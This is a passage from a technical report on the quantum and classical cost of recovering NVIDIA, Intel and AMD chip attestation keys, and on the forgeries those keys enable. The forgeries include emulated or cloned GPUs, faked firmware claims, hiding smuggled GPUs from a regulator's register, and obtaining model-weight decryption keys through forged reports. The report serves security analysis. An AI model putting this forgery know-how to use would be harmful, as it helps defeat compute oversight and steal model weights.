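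*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), by a team largely at Google, changed most people's expectations. It estimates that the computation needs either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would then take 18 to 23 minutes. This assumes superconducting qubits that fail about once in a thousand operations and connect only to their four nearest neighbours, so the machine would be roughly a much larger version of Google's existing processors.

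The team withheld its circuits for fear of misuse and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets readers verify that a circuit of the stated size works without seeing it. Schrottenloher (2026) soon published complete circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, with about 1.5 per cent more qubits and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer gates than the team's.

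Schrottenloher's paper is also more useful for judging attestation. Babbush and colleagues estimated the resources needed to break secp256k1, Bitcoin's curve, whose prime has a special form that simplifies the arithmetic. No attestation chain in the inventory uses that curve. Schrottenloher gives a second set of circuits that work for any prime, and so for P-256. They need about 84 million Toffoli gates with 1,460 logical qubits, or 106 million with 1,210, nearly 50% more gates than the same designs need for secp256k1. At the speed Babbush and colleagues assume, about 15 microseconds per gate, computing one P-256 key would take 21 to 27 minutes.

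The estimates are still falling. In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) start from a newer design for Bitcoin's curve, with 1,457 logical qubits and 39 million Toffoli gates, and split the computation into 102 shorter runs of 1,246 qubits and 11.9 million gates each. This increases the total time to about five hours at the same speed. But a quantum computer has to keep its state intact only until a run ends, so shorter runs tolerate a higher error rate, and an attacker with an early, unreliable machine would gladly accept the extra hours.

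Nobody seems to have published a comparably modern estimate for P-384, the curve that matters most for NVIDIA's chips, but Schrottenloher's circuits give a fair idea. The number of gates needed to add two points grows with the square of the key length, and the number of additions grows roughly in proportion to the key length. A P-384 key would then need about 3.4 times as many gates as a P-256 key, or 290 to 370 million, and would take a quantum computer 70 to 90 minutes, about an hour longer than a P-256 key. The gate count of the 2017 circuit grows at a similar rate, and its general formula gives 3,484 logical qubits and about 4.5 × 10¹¹ Toffoli gates for P-384.

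In 2019 Gidney and Ekerå estimated that a quantum computer with about 20 million physical qubits could factor an RSA-2048 modulus in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of several days. The latest estimate, from *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), is 2,358 logical qubits and just under a billion Toffoli gates. The computation would take 2.66 days with a million physical qubits, or 16.2 hours with 3.18 million.

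AMD uses RSA-4096 for its root and intermediate keys. The easiest way to estimate the resources needed to break it is with the formula Gidney and Ekerå gave for their 2019 circuit, which uses roughly 3n logical qubits and 0.3n³ Toffoli gates for an n-bit modulus. Going from 2048 to 4096 bits doubles the qubits to about 12,400 and multiplies the gates by eight, to about 21 billion. If the newest circuit scales the same way, it would need about eight billion gates, and a machine with two or three million physical qubits would probably take weeks to run it.

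| Key | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | about 1,460 | 84 million | Schrottenloher |
| P-384 | about 2,200 | about 290 million | scaled up from P-256 |
| RSA-2048 | 2,358 | 980 million | *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* |
| RSA-4096 | about 4,700 | about 8 billion | scaled up from RSA-2048 |

Other kinds of hardware could do the same work with far fewer physical qubits, if they performed as hoped. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing a private key would take about 30,000 qubits and one hour for Bitcoin's curve, and 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days for RSA-2048. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit built so that one of the two main kinds of error almost never happens. Most of the team work at Alice & Bob, which makes cat qubits. Their RSA-2048 estimate assumes that a qubit goes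 about 100 years without such an error, and they concede that even the two months required by their easiest benchmark is far beyond anything measured so far. If a qubit went only one hour without such an error, RSA-2048 would take about 45,000 qubits. Neutral-atom computers store qubits in individual atoms and run much more slowly. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues cite an estimate that such a machine would need fewer than 10,000 atoms and take days to break a 256-bit curve.

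No existing machine comes close to this. According to Dallaire-Demers and colleagues, no one has yet run Shor's algorithm from start to finish on even a toy elliptic curve over a prime field. They have published a series of test curves for tracking progress, the smallest of which has 31 points and can be solved by hand. They describe computers capable of about a million error-corrected operations as plausibly within reach. Recovering a single P-256 key takes nearly a hundred times that many Toffoli gates, though one of the short runs designed by Guang and colleagues takes only about twelve times as many. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues expect the full 256-bit problem to be solved between 2027 and 2033. The early end of that range looks optimistic because it relies on aggressive assumptions about hardware.

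### The discoveries of December 2026

An attacker may not have to wait for a quantum computer. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use." The agencies named no algorithm and said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several algorithms, but did not call any of them broken or weakened.

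Cryptographers immediately tried to work out what the agencies had left unsaid. In the most careful attempt, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He reasons that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a serious threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and the agencies mention none. The NSA asked operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, a longer curve of the same family. The obvious candidate is P-256. The NSA did not ask operators to look for RSA, and it offered 3,072-bit RSA and P-384 as stopgaps for systems that cannot yet move to post-quantum signatures.

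Nadim Kobeissi, another cryptographer, thought this was weak evidence. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) summarises his argument that the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade ago, so its absence from a new document proves little. This is a good reason not to read much into the list alone, but it does less to explain why the NSA suddenly wanted everyone to move faster, or why it relaxed its long-standing opposition to hybrid key exchange, which combines an old algorithm with a post-quantum one.

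More evidence came within a week. On 3 December the security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken. He did not know the details, and he warned that cryptographers call a system "broken" if any attack on it needs less work than expected. Two days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses, while testing unreleased models, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses are in "the underlying mathematics", which rules out a software bug. They also wrote that the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. They are withholding their methods.

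The joint statement still did not mention elliptic curves, but on 8 December EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reported that Anthropic had identified the weakness in October and OpenAI had reproduced much of the result in November. Schneier's source and this report might go back to the same people, so they may not be independent. Even so, someone now probably has a non-quantum attack on 256-bit curves that beats Pollard's rho. No one outside the companies and the government knows how much better it is.

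There is less agreement about RSA. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, included it in his warning. But *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the *Financial Times* as saying that the discovery does not affect RSA, which fits Valsorda's reading of the NSA's list. On balance, RSA seems unaffected for now. Wang also suspects that the NSA already knew of the weakness when it dropped P-256 in 2015, which would explain the timing but is a guess.

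### Cook's arithmetic for the rumoured attack

The only figures in circulation come from a rumour reported in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026), a post by the mathematical consultant John D. Cook. The rumour is that a new algorithm cuts the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3 bits. P-256 would drop from 128 bits to about 85. Each bit of security doubles the attacker's work, so an attack would take roughly nine trillion times less work. P-384 would drop from 192 bits to 128, the level P-256 was thought to have.

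Cook estimates that the energy for an 85-bit attack would cost around $100 million, though his rough calculations ranged from $10 million to $1 billion. He notes that Justin Drake, a Bitcoin security researcher and a co-author of the Google-led estimate, told people with less than $10 million in assets that they need not act. Drake may have arrived at a similar figure or heard the same rumours.

On these assumptions, scaling Cook's middle figure up by another 43 bits for P-384 gives a cost of about 10²¹ dollars per key, millions of times the world's annual economic output. NVIDIA's device keys would be safe from this attack if they are all P-384, but a rich government could afford to compute Intel's P-256 keys.

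The price is extremely sensitive to the rumoured fraction, however. If the true figure were N/4 instead of N/3, P-256 would have 64 bits of security, and by the same scaling a key would cost about $40. P-384 would have 96 bits, and a key would cost about $160 billion. No reliable source has suggested N/4, but Cook's range covers only his uncertainty about energy and hardware, so anyone who plans around $100 million a key is assuming that the rumoured fraction is right. The fraction may also leave out factors, such as memory use, that would make the algorithm slower in practice. Later improvements could lower the price, since the first version of an attack is rarely the best.

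### Whether work on one key can be reused for the next

One AI data centre may have tens of thousands of device keys. An attacker who must repeat the full computation for each key faces a much larger task than one who can do most of the work once and reuse it. Reuse is possible in principle for elliptic curves, because every P-384 key uses the same curve and the same point G. Shor's algorithm can't share work between RSA keys in this way, because each key has its own modulus and the computation depends on it from the start.

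The savings on a quantum computer are modest. Babbush and colleagues point out that the first half of the computation involves only the curve, so a machine can complete it in advance and then produce a key 9 to 12 minutes after the attacker sees the certificate. The total work per key stays the same, because the machine has to repeat the first half before the next key. Litinski, whose designs Babbush and colleagues compare with their own, found a way to get several private keys from a single execution by reusing part of the quantum state. By also sharing some of the arithmetic between keys, he reduced the work from about 200 million Toffoli gates for one key to about 50 million per key. Doing this for nine keys at once takes about 27,000 logical qubits, so it would suit a large, mature machine better than the first one able to compute a key.

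Babbush and colleagues also describe a worse attack, in which a single quantum computation creates a permanent back door that anyone can then use on an ordinary computer. It works on some cryptocurrency systems whose designers used a secret number to set them up and then discarded it. Ordinary ECDSA signatures have no such shared secret, so no single quantum computation could break every key on a curve.

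A quantum attacker therefore needs machine time for every key, but the machine is reusable. At 21 minutes per P-256 key, it could recover about 25,000 of them a year, or around 7,000 P-384 keys. If owning and running it cost $100 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a P-256 key would cost about $4,000 and a P-384 key about $14,000. An H100 sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so ordinary device keys could well be worth attacking once such a machine existed, though device owners would have to compete for machine time with people seeking bank secrets and bitcoin.

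Reusing work across keys could matter far more for an attack run on ordinary computers. Pollard's rho already allows some reuse. If an attacker has recovered one private key d and kept the points computed along the way, each stored point is a known multiple of G, and a search for a second key succeeds as soon as it reaches any of them. The total work grows with the square root of the number of keys, so recovering ten thousand keys takes about a hundred times as much work as recovering one. This doesn't help against P-256 at full strength, because recovering even the first key is impossible. If the new method allowed the same kind of reuse, Cook's $100 million for one key would become $1 million per key for ten thousand keys.

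An older case was much worse. Before elliptic curves became common, many servers used discrete logarithms modulo a large prime, and most of them used the same few primes. In 2015 the Logjam attack showed that after a large one-time computation of about a week for one 512-bit prime, attackers could break any connection that used it in about a minute. Pappalardo and colleagues recall that 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites still accepted primes that short, and that two primes covered 92 per cent of those sites.

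The int08h post suggests some things the new attack might need besides the public key. One is a giant table that the attacker would compute once for each curve. In that case, an attacker who had paid to compute the first P-256 private key could compute nearly all the others at little extra cost, so every Intel device key would be worth attacking along with the root.

Alternatively, the attack may need many signatures from the same key. An operator trying to fake evidence about its own machines could easily collect these by repeatedly requesting attestation reports. A manufacturer's root key signs only a handful of certificates in its lifetime, so it would be much safer than the device keys below it.

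If the attack needs only the public key and reuses no work from one key to the next, the attacker pays the full price for each key. At a price near Cook's figure, recovering a device key to fake one machine makes little sense, because the same money would buy thousands of real GPUs. An attacker with $100 million to spend on a single P-256 key would choose one that can certify other keys.

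## What an adversary can fake with one chip's key

Suppose someone has computed one chip's device key from its certificate. The person most likely to want the key is the chip's operator, who already has the certificates and controls the server that relays every message to the chip. With the key, software on that server can answer a verifier's request itself instead of passing it to the chip, which makes three forgeries possible.

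An operator with a genuine chip's key can make the chip appear to run approved firmware while it runs something else. The options are limited, because an H100 loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the chip's key cannot sign firmware. The operator could keep an old signed version with a known flaw, exploit that flaw to run altered code, or run current firmware with its protections switched off. For example, an operator who disliked a usage limit in the newest version could stay on the previous one and report the newest.

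An emulated chip is software that answers as if it were a genuine chip, with no GPU behind it. It must use the identity NVIDIA issued to a real chip, because inventing serial numbers requires a manufacturer's key. The real chip's owner may since have sold, broken or scrapped it. If 500 of an operator's 10,000 declared GPUs had failed, the operator could still report 10,000 after recovering 500 keys.

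An adversary can clone a chip's identity so that a second machine uses it while the original still does. The second machine may well contain a real GPU. For example, if a government had flagged a smuggled chip's number, the owner could make that chip attest under a registered chip's number.

In all three cases, one recovered key gives the adversary one device number. Faking a data centre of 10,000 GPUs would therefore require 10,000 keys. The quantum computer in the earlier estimate could recover about 7,000 P-384 keys a year, so recovering them all would take it almost a year and a half.

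### Which checks each forgery passes

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every claim that NVIDIA's verifiers can return about one GPU. Of the 31 claims in the current version, 13 concern the files of reference values, such as whether the verifier could download them and whether their signatures are valid. A forgery passes these checks because the files are genuine, and the forger only has to name a firmware version that exists.

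Most of the other entries depend on the certificates and the signed report. These entries include the GPU's model and device number, whether secure boot is on, and whether debugging is off. A remote verifier has no independent way to check them, so it accepts whatever the signed evidence supports.

| Check | Genuine chip, false firmware claim | Emulated chip | Cloned identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Passes with the chip's own certificates | Passes with copies of a real chip's certificates | Passes; both machines send the same certificates |
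| Revocation status | Passes until someone reports the key | Passes, even if the real chip is scrap, until someone reports it | Passes; revocation would also shut out the original |
| Firmware match between certificate and report | Depends on which key the adversary has | Depends on which key the adversary has | Depends on which key the adversary has |
| Report signature | Passes | Passes | Passes |
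| Nonce | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Reference values | Passes with published values | Passes with published values | Passes with published values |
| Model, secure boot, debugging | Passes; the model is true, the rest may be false | Passes, though there is no chip to describe | Passes; describes the original or nothing real |
| Device number against a register | Passes, and the number is true | Passes if the register lists the borrowed identity | Passes at either site, but two machines use the number |

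The ordinary sequence can stop someone who has a device key only in the firmware-match row. The last row could expose a clone, but only to a verifier that compares reports from different places, because the reports from both machines would pass if judged separately.

An operator forging a report can fill in even the measurements that have no published reference value. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists 51 records for that network adapter. Only 17 have published values, and another 32 are reserved and always hold the same filler. The remaining two are specific to each device and contain a hash of its hardware configuration and a block of debugging data that includes its unique identifier. An outsider would have to guess these two, but the operator can copy them from a genuine report, and a verifier that has never seen the device has nothing to compare them with.

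One optional entry in NVIDIA's list could make forgery harder. It records the GPU's physical links to the switches that connect it to its neighbours. If the verifier also requires reports from the switches and checks them against this entry, a forger who emulates the whole group needs the switches' keys as well.

### Why a fresh nonce gives no protection

A matching nonce and a valid signature show only that somebody with the private key signed the report after the request went out. A forger with the recovered key can receive the nonce, write it into a new report and sign it, which takes an ordinary processor a few milliseconds at most. An ECDSA signature depends on the message, the private key and a random number chosen for that signature, none of which ties the calculation to a particular chip.

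Longer nonces, more frequent requests and tight deadlines fail for the same reason. Tight deadlines may even help the forger, because a real GPU has to collect its measurements before signing them, whereas an emulator can have them ready.

The nonce still prevents anyone without the key from forging a valid response, and a forger who has the key must keep a machine online to respond. NVIDIA's revocation check uses a second nonce, which shows that a "good" response is new, but not that NVIDIA knows the key has been recovered.

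### Why the layer of the recovered key matters

Someone who recovers an H100's attestation key can sign any report, but can't change the key's certificate, so the firmware hash in that certificate stays as the chip wrote it.

Under DICE, only a chip that started with that firmware can derive the key, but an adversary who computes the key from the certificate doesn't need to start any firmware. The hash still limits what the adversary can claim if the verifier compares the hash with the report.

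NVIDIA makes this comparison for its GPUs. If the certificate names version 1 and the report lists version 2, the firmware-match entry comes back false. A verifier that skipped the comparison would find a valid chain, a valid signature and values that all match the references for version 2, so it would accept the report. An earlier version of NVIDIA's list included the comparison in a single result for the whole certificate chain. The comparison now has its own entry, so a customer can more easily confirm that the verifier made it.

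Even with the comparison, an adversarial operator can lie about which firmware a chip is running now. Suppose a chip runs version 2, which is approved, and the operator recovers the attestation key for that version. The operator then changes the chip's firmware. The chip can no longer derive the old key, but the operator has a copy and can keep sending the old certificate with new reports, which will still pass the comparison. The comparison therefore limits the operator to claiming firmware that the chip has run at some time. When verifiers start to require version 3, the operator has to load version 3 at least once and recover another key.

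The certificates also cover only part of a report. On the ConnectX-8, two records should match the hashes in the L5 and L6 certificates, but no certificate directly fixes the other 15 records that have reference values. One of these gives the status of debug tokens, which can unlock a device for troubleshooting. Its reference value is all zeros, and someone with the signing key could write zeros there whatever the true status was.

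An adversary who recovers a key lower in the chain faces fewer of these limits, as the table shows for the three device keys in NVIDIA's BlueField-3 chain.

| Recovered key | What its holder can claim | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| L6, which signs reports | Only the firmware named in the existing L5 and L6 certificates; other records can be false | When verifiers reject that firmware |
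| L5, which certifies L6 keys | Any firmware after the first layer, because the holder can certify a new L6 key with any hash | When verifiers reject that first layer |
| L4, the permanent identity | Any firmware and any configuration, because the holder can issue both later certificates | When NVIDIA revokes the L4 certificate or verifiers stop trusting its issuer |

A forger with the L4 key can pass the firmware-match check every time by writing the approved hash into both the new certificates and the report, which the verifier compares. The H100's identity key allows the same forgery because it directly certifies the key that signs reports.

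An adversary would nearly always choose the lowest key. All of these keys are probably P-384, so each takes about the same effort to recover, and every verifier receives a chain containing all their certificates. The exception would be an attack that needs many signatures from the same key, because the L6 key signs a report whenever a verifier requests one, but the L4 key signs a certificate only when the device starts.

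The more powerful kind of key is an easier target on Intel's processors. It is the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), a P-256 key, and someone who recovered it could certify an attestation key of their own.

### AMD's keys for each firmware version

AMD ties firmware to keys by version number instead of by hash. Its earlier encrypted-virtualisation chips had one permanent key, and the firmware version was only a field in the report, so anyone who obtained the key could fill in any version. SEV-SNP replaced that key with the version-specific VCEK.

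Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how the chip derives these keys. Version numbers run from 0 to 255. The boot code takes the chip's secret as the value for version 255 and hashes it repeatedly to get the values for lower versions:

s₂₅₄ = H(s₂₅₅), s₂₅₃ = H(s₂₅₄), and so on,

where H is a one-way hash. It stops at the version of the firmware it is about to load and erases the values above. Firmware at version 20 can therefore work out the value for version 19 by hashing once more, but it would have to reverse the hash to get the value for version 21. The chip repeats the procedure for each layer of firmware, and the VCEK comes out at the end.

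The scheme deliberately lets new firmware use old keys, so that customers can move stored secrets from one version to the next. It prevents old firmware from using new keys, so a chip that still runs a flawed version cannot sign as a repaired one, even if an attacker fully controls the flawed firmware.

An adversary who computes a VCEK's private key from its certificate gets less than this. The chip derives the key one-way from the hashed values, so the adversary cannot recover them from the private key or continue down the chain to older versions. A recovered VCEK signs only for one chip at one combination of patch levels. If the adversary claims a newer level, the verifier fetches the certificate for that level, finds a different public key, and rejects the signature.

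An update therefore forces the adversary to recover another key for every chip once verifiers require the new patch level. Recovering new keys for 10,000 AMD processors would take almost a year and a half of quantum computing, so AMD could keep the adversary permanently behind by raising the required level once a year. NVIDIA's L4 keys never change, so the adversary would have to recover them only once. AMD's specification contradicts itself on whether its server issues certificates for future patch levels. If the server does, the adversary would gain some time.

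A verifier can easily lose this protection by checking the wrong version number. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), an operator can install new firmware while the chip keeps signing with the old version's key, which gives customers time to fetch new certificates. The report therefore lists both the installed version and the version whose key signed it, and only the second has to match the certificate. A forger with an old key could list the latest version as installed, and the report would look just like one from an honest operator partway through an update. The verifier should apply its minimum to the version whose key signed the report.

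Old keys also do not expire in practice. AMD makes each VCEK certificate valid for seven years from about the day it is requested, so a recovered key for a long-outdated firmware version can have a new certificate. A verifier that sets no minimum patch level would accept the key.

Cloud providers may instead use the VLEK, a key that AMD defines as unique to a provider and a firmware version. Its certificate names the provider, whereas a VCEK certificate names the chip, so strictly it is not a device key. Someone who recovered it could sign as any machine on which that provider used it, within one product line and at one set of patch levels, rather than as a single chip. After an update, the adversary would need to recover a new key, but only one instead of thousands. Customers may be unable to choose the VCEK, since AMD lets the operator disable it for a virtual machine.

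### What key recovery does not give, compared with extraction

A public key contains no information about the chip's other secrets, and the adversary cannot derive them from the signing key, so an AMD chip's root secret stays safe. This is less clear for the H100, because Gu and colleagues describe the identity key as itself burned into the fuses. Recovering it would reveal the contents of those fuses, and NVIDIA has not said whether the chip derives anything else from them. Secrets stored elsewhere in the chip would stay hidden.

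The keys that encrypt data are also separate from the device key. When a protected virtual machine starts to use an H100, the driver and the GPU negotiate a new master secret and derive the session's encryption and integrity keys from it. Gu and colleagues' counts add up to 44 such keys: six for the processor that manages the GPU, six for its security processor and 32 for the engines that copy data. The device key is used to authenticate the GPU in this negotiation, so someone who recovers it later cannot use it to decrypt a session recorded earlier.

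An attacker might still want to keep that recording. If the negotiation uses elliptic curves, the public values exchanged in it are open to the same mathematical attack as a certificate, though the attacker would have to break each session separately.

There may be an exception on AMD's chips. A protected virtual machine can ask the firmware for a key, for instance to encrypt files on a disk. AMD says that the firmware always mixes a root key into the result, and that the virtual machine can choose the VCEK as that root key. The other inputs are mostly settings and measurements from the machine's launch, many of which the operator knows. If the firmware uses the VCEK's private key, someone who recovered that key might be able to calculate the disk key too. But the specification doesn't give the formula, and the firmware may instead use the secret value from which it derives the VCEK. Anyone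 who relies on such keys for long-term storage should ask AMD which one the firmware uses.

A recovered key doesn't provide any computing power. An H100 can do several hundred trillion 16-bit operations a second, far more than the ordinary server imitating it. The imitation can only pass checks of identity and firmware. An operator can use it to make a data centre appear to hold more chips than it does. Hiding chips doesn't require forgery, because the operator can leave them undeclared.

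Extraction can yield much more from a single chip. Shen and Qin used software alone to obtain the root secret of one of AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, which gave them the keys for every firmware version. The table compares this kind of extraction with key recovery.

| | Key recovery | Extraction of the root secret |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary needs | The certificate and enough computing power | Access to the chip, and a flaw or laboratory equipment |
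| Which chips are exposed | Any with a weak enough key type, including ones that are switched off or scrapped | Those that have the flaw and that the adversary can reach |
| Keys for other firmware versions | A separate computation for each, unless the key can certify others | All of them |
| Keys for stored data | No, with the possible exception on AMD's chips | Those derived from the secret |
| Effect of better hardware protection | None | May stop it |

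The second row matters most to someone judging a population of chips. A manufacturer can tell customers which models have a hardware flaw, and verifiers can reject those models. But key recovery would expose every model with the same type of key at once, including those with excellent hardware. The forged reports look the same either way, so a verifier that caught one could not tell from it how the adversary got the key.

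### A registered chip that leaves the country

Suppose a cloud company imports 1,000 GPUs into Malaysia. The exporter's register links their device numbers to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. Once a day, a regulator's server 30 kilometres away requests a report from every GPU and times each reply. The company then secretly sells the GPUs to a buyer in Shenzhen and leaves ordinary servers in the racks.

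Without the chips' keys, the company would have to forward each nonce to Shenzhen, have the real GPU sign a report there, and send the report back to the regulator. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so the round trip through optical fibre takes at least 25 milliseconds, compared with well below one millisecond for a chip on site. A regulator that knew how long a GPU takes to prepare its report would notice the difference.

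With the keys, the servers near Kuala Lumpur sign the reports themselves, which removes the extra delay. The morning after the move, the regulator still sees the same 1,000 device numbers, valid certificates, good revocation status, matching nonces, approved firmware, and replies from the right distance. If the company makes the switch between two daily requests, the record also has no gap.

The regulator can still reasonably believe that NVIDIA issued those 1,000 identities and that someone with the matching keys answered from near Kuala Lumpur. The timing test correctly located the servers that signed, but the regulator can't conclude that any GPU is there.

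The GPUs in Shenzhen keep working, since a GPU can train a model without attesting. The buyer only needs to avoid customers and services that would ask for an attestation report, because a report would make the same number appear in two places.

At the illustrative price of $14,000 per P-384 key, recovering 1,000 keys would cost $14 million and take one quantum computer seven to nine weeks. The GPUs would be worth tens of millions of dollars, so the buyer would have to pay well above the normal price. The company might do better to move only 50 GPUs, because it would need far fewer keys and an inspector who opened a few racks at random would probably find real GPUs.

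Nobody could do this to NVIDIA's chips in December 2026, assuming their keys are P-384. But GPUs and registers last for years, so a register set up now may still be in use when that changes.

### Secrets released to a false chip

A company that rents computers to run its model can encrypt the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and give the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. An adversary who forges the attestation report gets the key and can decrypt the weights.

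In the first case, the server's processor is genuine, but an adversary has recovered the GPU's key. The customer's software runs safely in its protected virtual machine and opens an encrypted session with the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that the two communicate using SPDM, a protocol in which the device can sign its side of the key exchange to prove that nobody is intercepting the session. The adversary can use the recovered key to produce that signature and negotiate the master secret in the GPU's place. The customer's software then encrypts the weights with keys that the adversary also has. If the server contains a real GPU, the adversary can pass the work to it, and the customer will get correct answers.

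A thief would gain even more from the processor's key, because the weights reach the processor first. Ordinary software posing as a protected virtual machine would receive the decryption key directly. The GPU and its report could both be genuine, since a GPU's report doesn't show whether the connected processor is protected. Intel's combined check would pass with a forged processor report and a genuine GPU report.

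Recovering an Intel server processor's key would cost around $100 million by Cook's middle estimate. The weights of a leading model may well be worth more, and a state might pay that much for reasons other than money.

A regulator can recover from forged attestation more fully than a customer whose model weights are stolen. The company has to deceive the regulator every day, and a regulator that discovers the fraud in Malaysia can correct its register and start looking for the chips. A thief has to pass attestation only once to get a customer's weights. Revoking the certificate afterwards protects later customers but does not recover the stolen weights.

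## What researchers did with attestation keys taken from real chips

Researchers have extracted several device keys from working processors and used them to deceive verifiers, though nobody has publicly computed such a key from its certificate. A verifier receives the same signature however the forger got the key, so these experiments are good evidence of what a forger could do with a computed key. Most of the experiments involved the Intel and AMD processors that sit beside the GPUs in AI servers. None extracted a key from a GPU, but in one, AI workloads passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without protection.

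### WireTap and the blockchain networks

Some blockchain networks let strangers' machines process other people's private data if each machine first sends an attestation report showing that it is running the network's software inside a trusted execution environment. Nobody inspects the machines in person, so the networks rely almost entirely on attestation.

In September 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced WireTap, an attack on Intel's SGX. They fitted a device between a server's processor and its memory and worked out the machine's attestation key from the traffic between the two. According to SC Media, this took them no more than 45 minutes with second-hand electronics. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that the key "allows any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

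*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how the researchers then tried this on four networks. One was the test version of Secret, a network that runs programs on encrypted data. The researchers' machine joined with a forged report, and the network sent it the consensus seed, a secret that the nodes share and use to derive their encryption keys. A company could lose its model weights the same way.

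SC Media also names Phala, a similar network, and Crust, which pays its members to store files. Crust uses SGX to check that members hold those files, so a member with an extracted key could claim storage that does not exist. An inspector counting GPUs faces a similar problem.

The researchers advised network operators to stop accepting arbitrary machines as trusted nodes and require further permission. But WireTap worked only on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4, an older type of memory, so operators could still hope that newer servers were safe.

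### TEE.fail and Intel's highest trust status

That hope lasted about a month, until 28 October 2025, when much the same team disclosed an attack on DDR5, the memory in current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues again obtained keys by observing the traffic between processor and memory. They built their equipment for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000, which had helped defenders of these systems dismiss physical attacks as work for expensive laboratories. The forum post gives the time needed as about 15 minutes.

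The team worked on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's list of affected products also includes the fourth generation and Xeon 6. The team extracted different material from different systems.

| System | Key extracted | What the key allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | The machine's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) | Certifying new attestation keys and signing any SGX or TDX report |
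| Secret's software inside SGX | One node's private key | Obtaining the network's master key without forging a report |
| AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Signing keys of a program inside a protected virtual machine | Signing as that program, though not as the chip |

The AMD result is serious for a customer who keeps keys in such a virtual machine. But the team did not report extracting a VCEK, so this result did not let them forge an AMD attestation report.

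The PCK let the team do much more. They used it to certify an attestation key they had generated themselves. An uncompromised machine would have used a key from a component signed by Intel. The certificate chain was valid up to Intel's root, and they could sign reports on any computer, including one without SGX or TDX. Someone who computed a PCK from its certificate could do the same.

The forged reports also received the status "UpToDate", the highest that Intel's verification gives. It means that the platform has all the current security patches, as the machine that the key came from did. According to the forum post, a report that the team filled with nonsensical measurements still verified as UpToDate. The status describes only the platform, and it is the customer's job to catch such measurements by comparing them with the ones expected for the virtual machine. But the result does show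 that the forger could write anything into the report, and that full patching did not prevent the forgery.

The team then attacked services built on TDX. One was BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. It uses TDX to stop the operators of its machines from seeing or exploiting customers' pending transactions. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of customers without detection. They tested the attack on a non-production instance, so no customer lost money.

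The researchers also attacked Secret, whose currency had a market value of $57 million. They could have joined the network with a forged report, as WireTap had, but they extracted a node's own key directly to show that protecting Intel's attestation components would not be enough. Key recovery would allow this direct extraction only if the node's public key was also exposed and weak. Otherwise, the attacker would have to forge a report and wait for the network to send the secret.

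An operator who already owns an Intel server can extract its key for far less than the $100 million or so that Cook estimates for computing a P-256 key, so they would have little reason to compute one. Extraction does require someone to open every server, and at 15 minutes each, 10,000 processors would take at least 2,500 hours. Computing keys would matter most to an attacker who cannot physically access the machine, and for GPUs, whose keys nobody obtained by extraction.

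### How AI workloads passed NVIDIA's attestation without protection

Phala also makes dstack, a toolkit that lets developers run ordinary applications inside TDX virtual machines with few changes. Chuang and colleagues tested two applications that rely on it, one that hosts Jupyter notebooks, interactive documents in which many data scientists write code, and another that is a front end for a large language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their work ran outside any trusted execution environment.

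The team had no GPU key, so they took a report from a genuine NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. NVIDIA's checks would not catch this, because a real GPU with approved firmware and its protections switched on had signed the report.

A fresh nonce does not prevent this kind of borrowing, because the operator can pass it to the distant GPU to sign. The report then shows that a genuine GPU has just signed the nonce, but it does not identify the virtual machine that will use the GPU.

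In an honest system, the processor's side ties the GPU's report to the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer checks a TDX report on the virtual machine and a separate report from the GPU. The TDX report shows that the virtual machine is running approved software, which is supposed to check the GPU it is connected to and open an encrypted session with it. The customer believes that the two reports belong together because the approved software would not have combined them otherwise. With the extracted Intel key, the team could falsely claim that the approved software was running, and nothing else tied the GPU's report to their machine.

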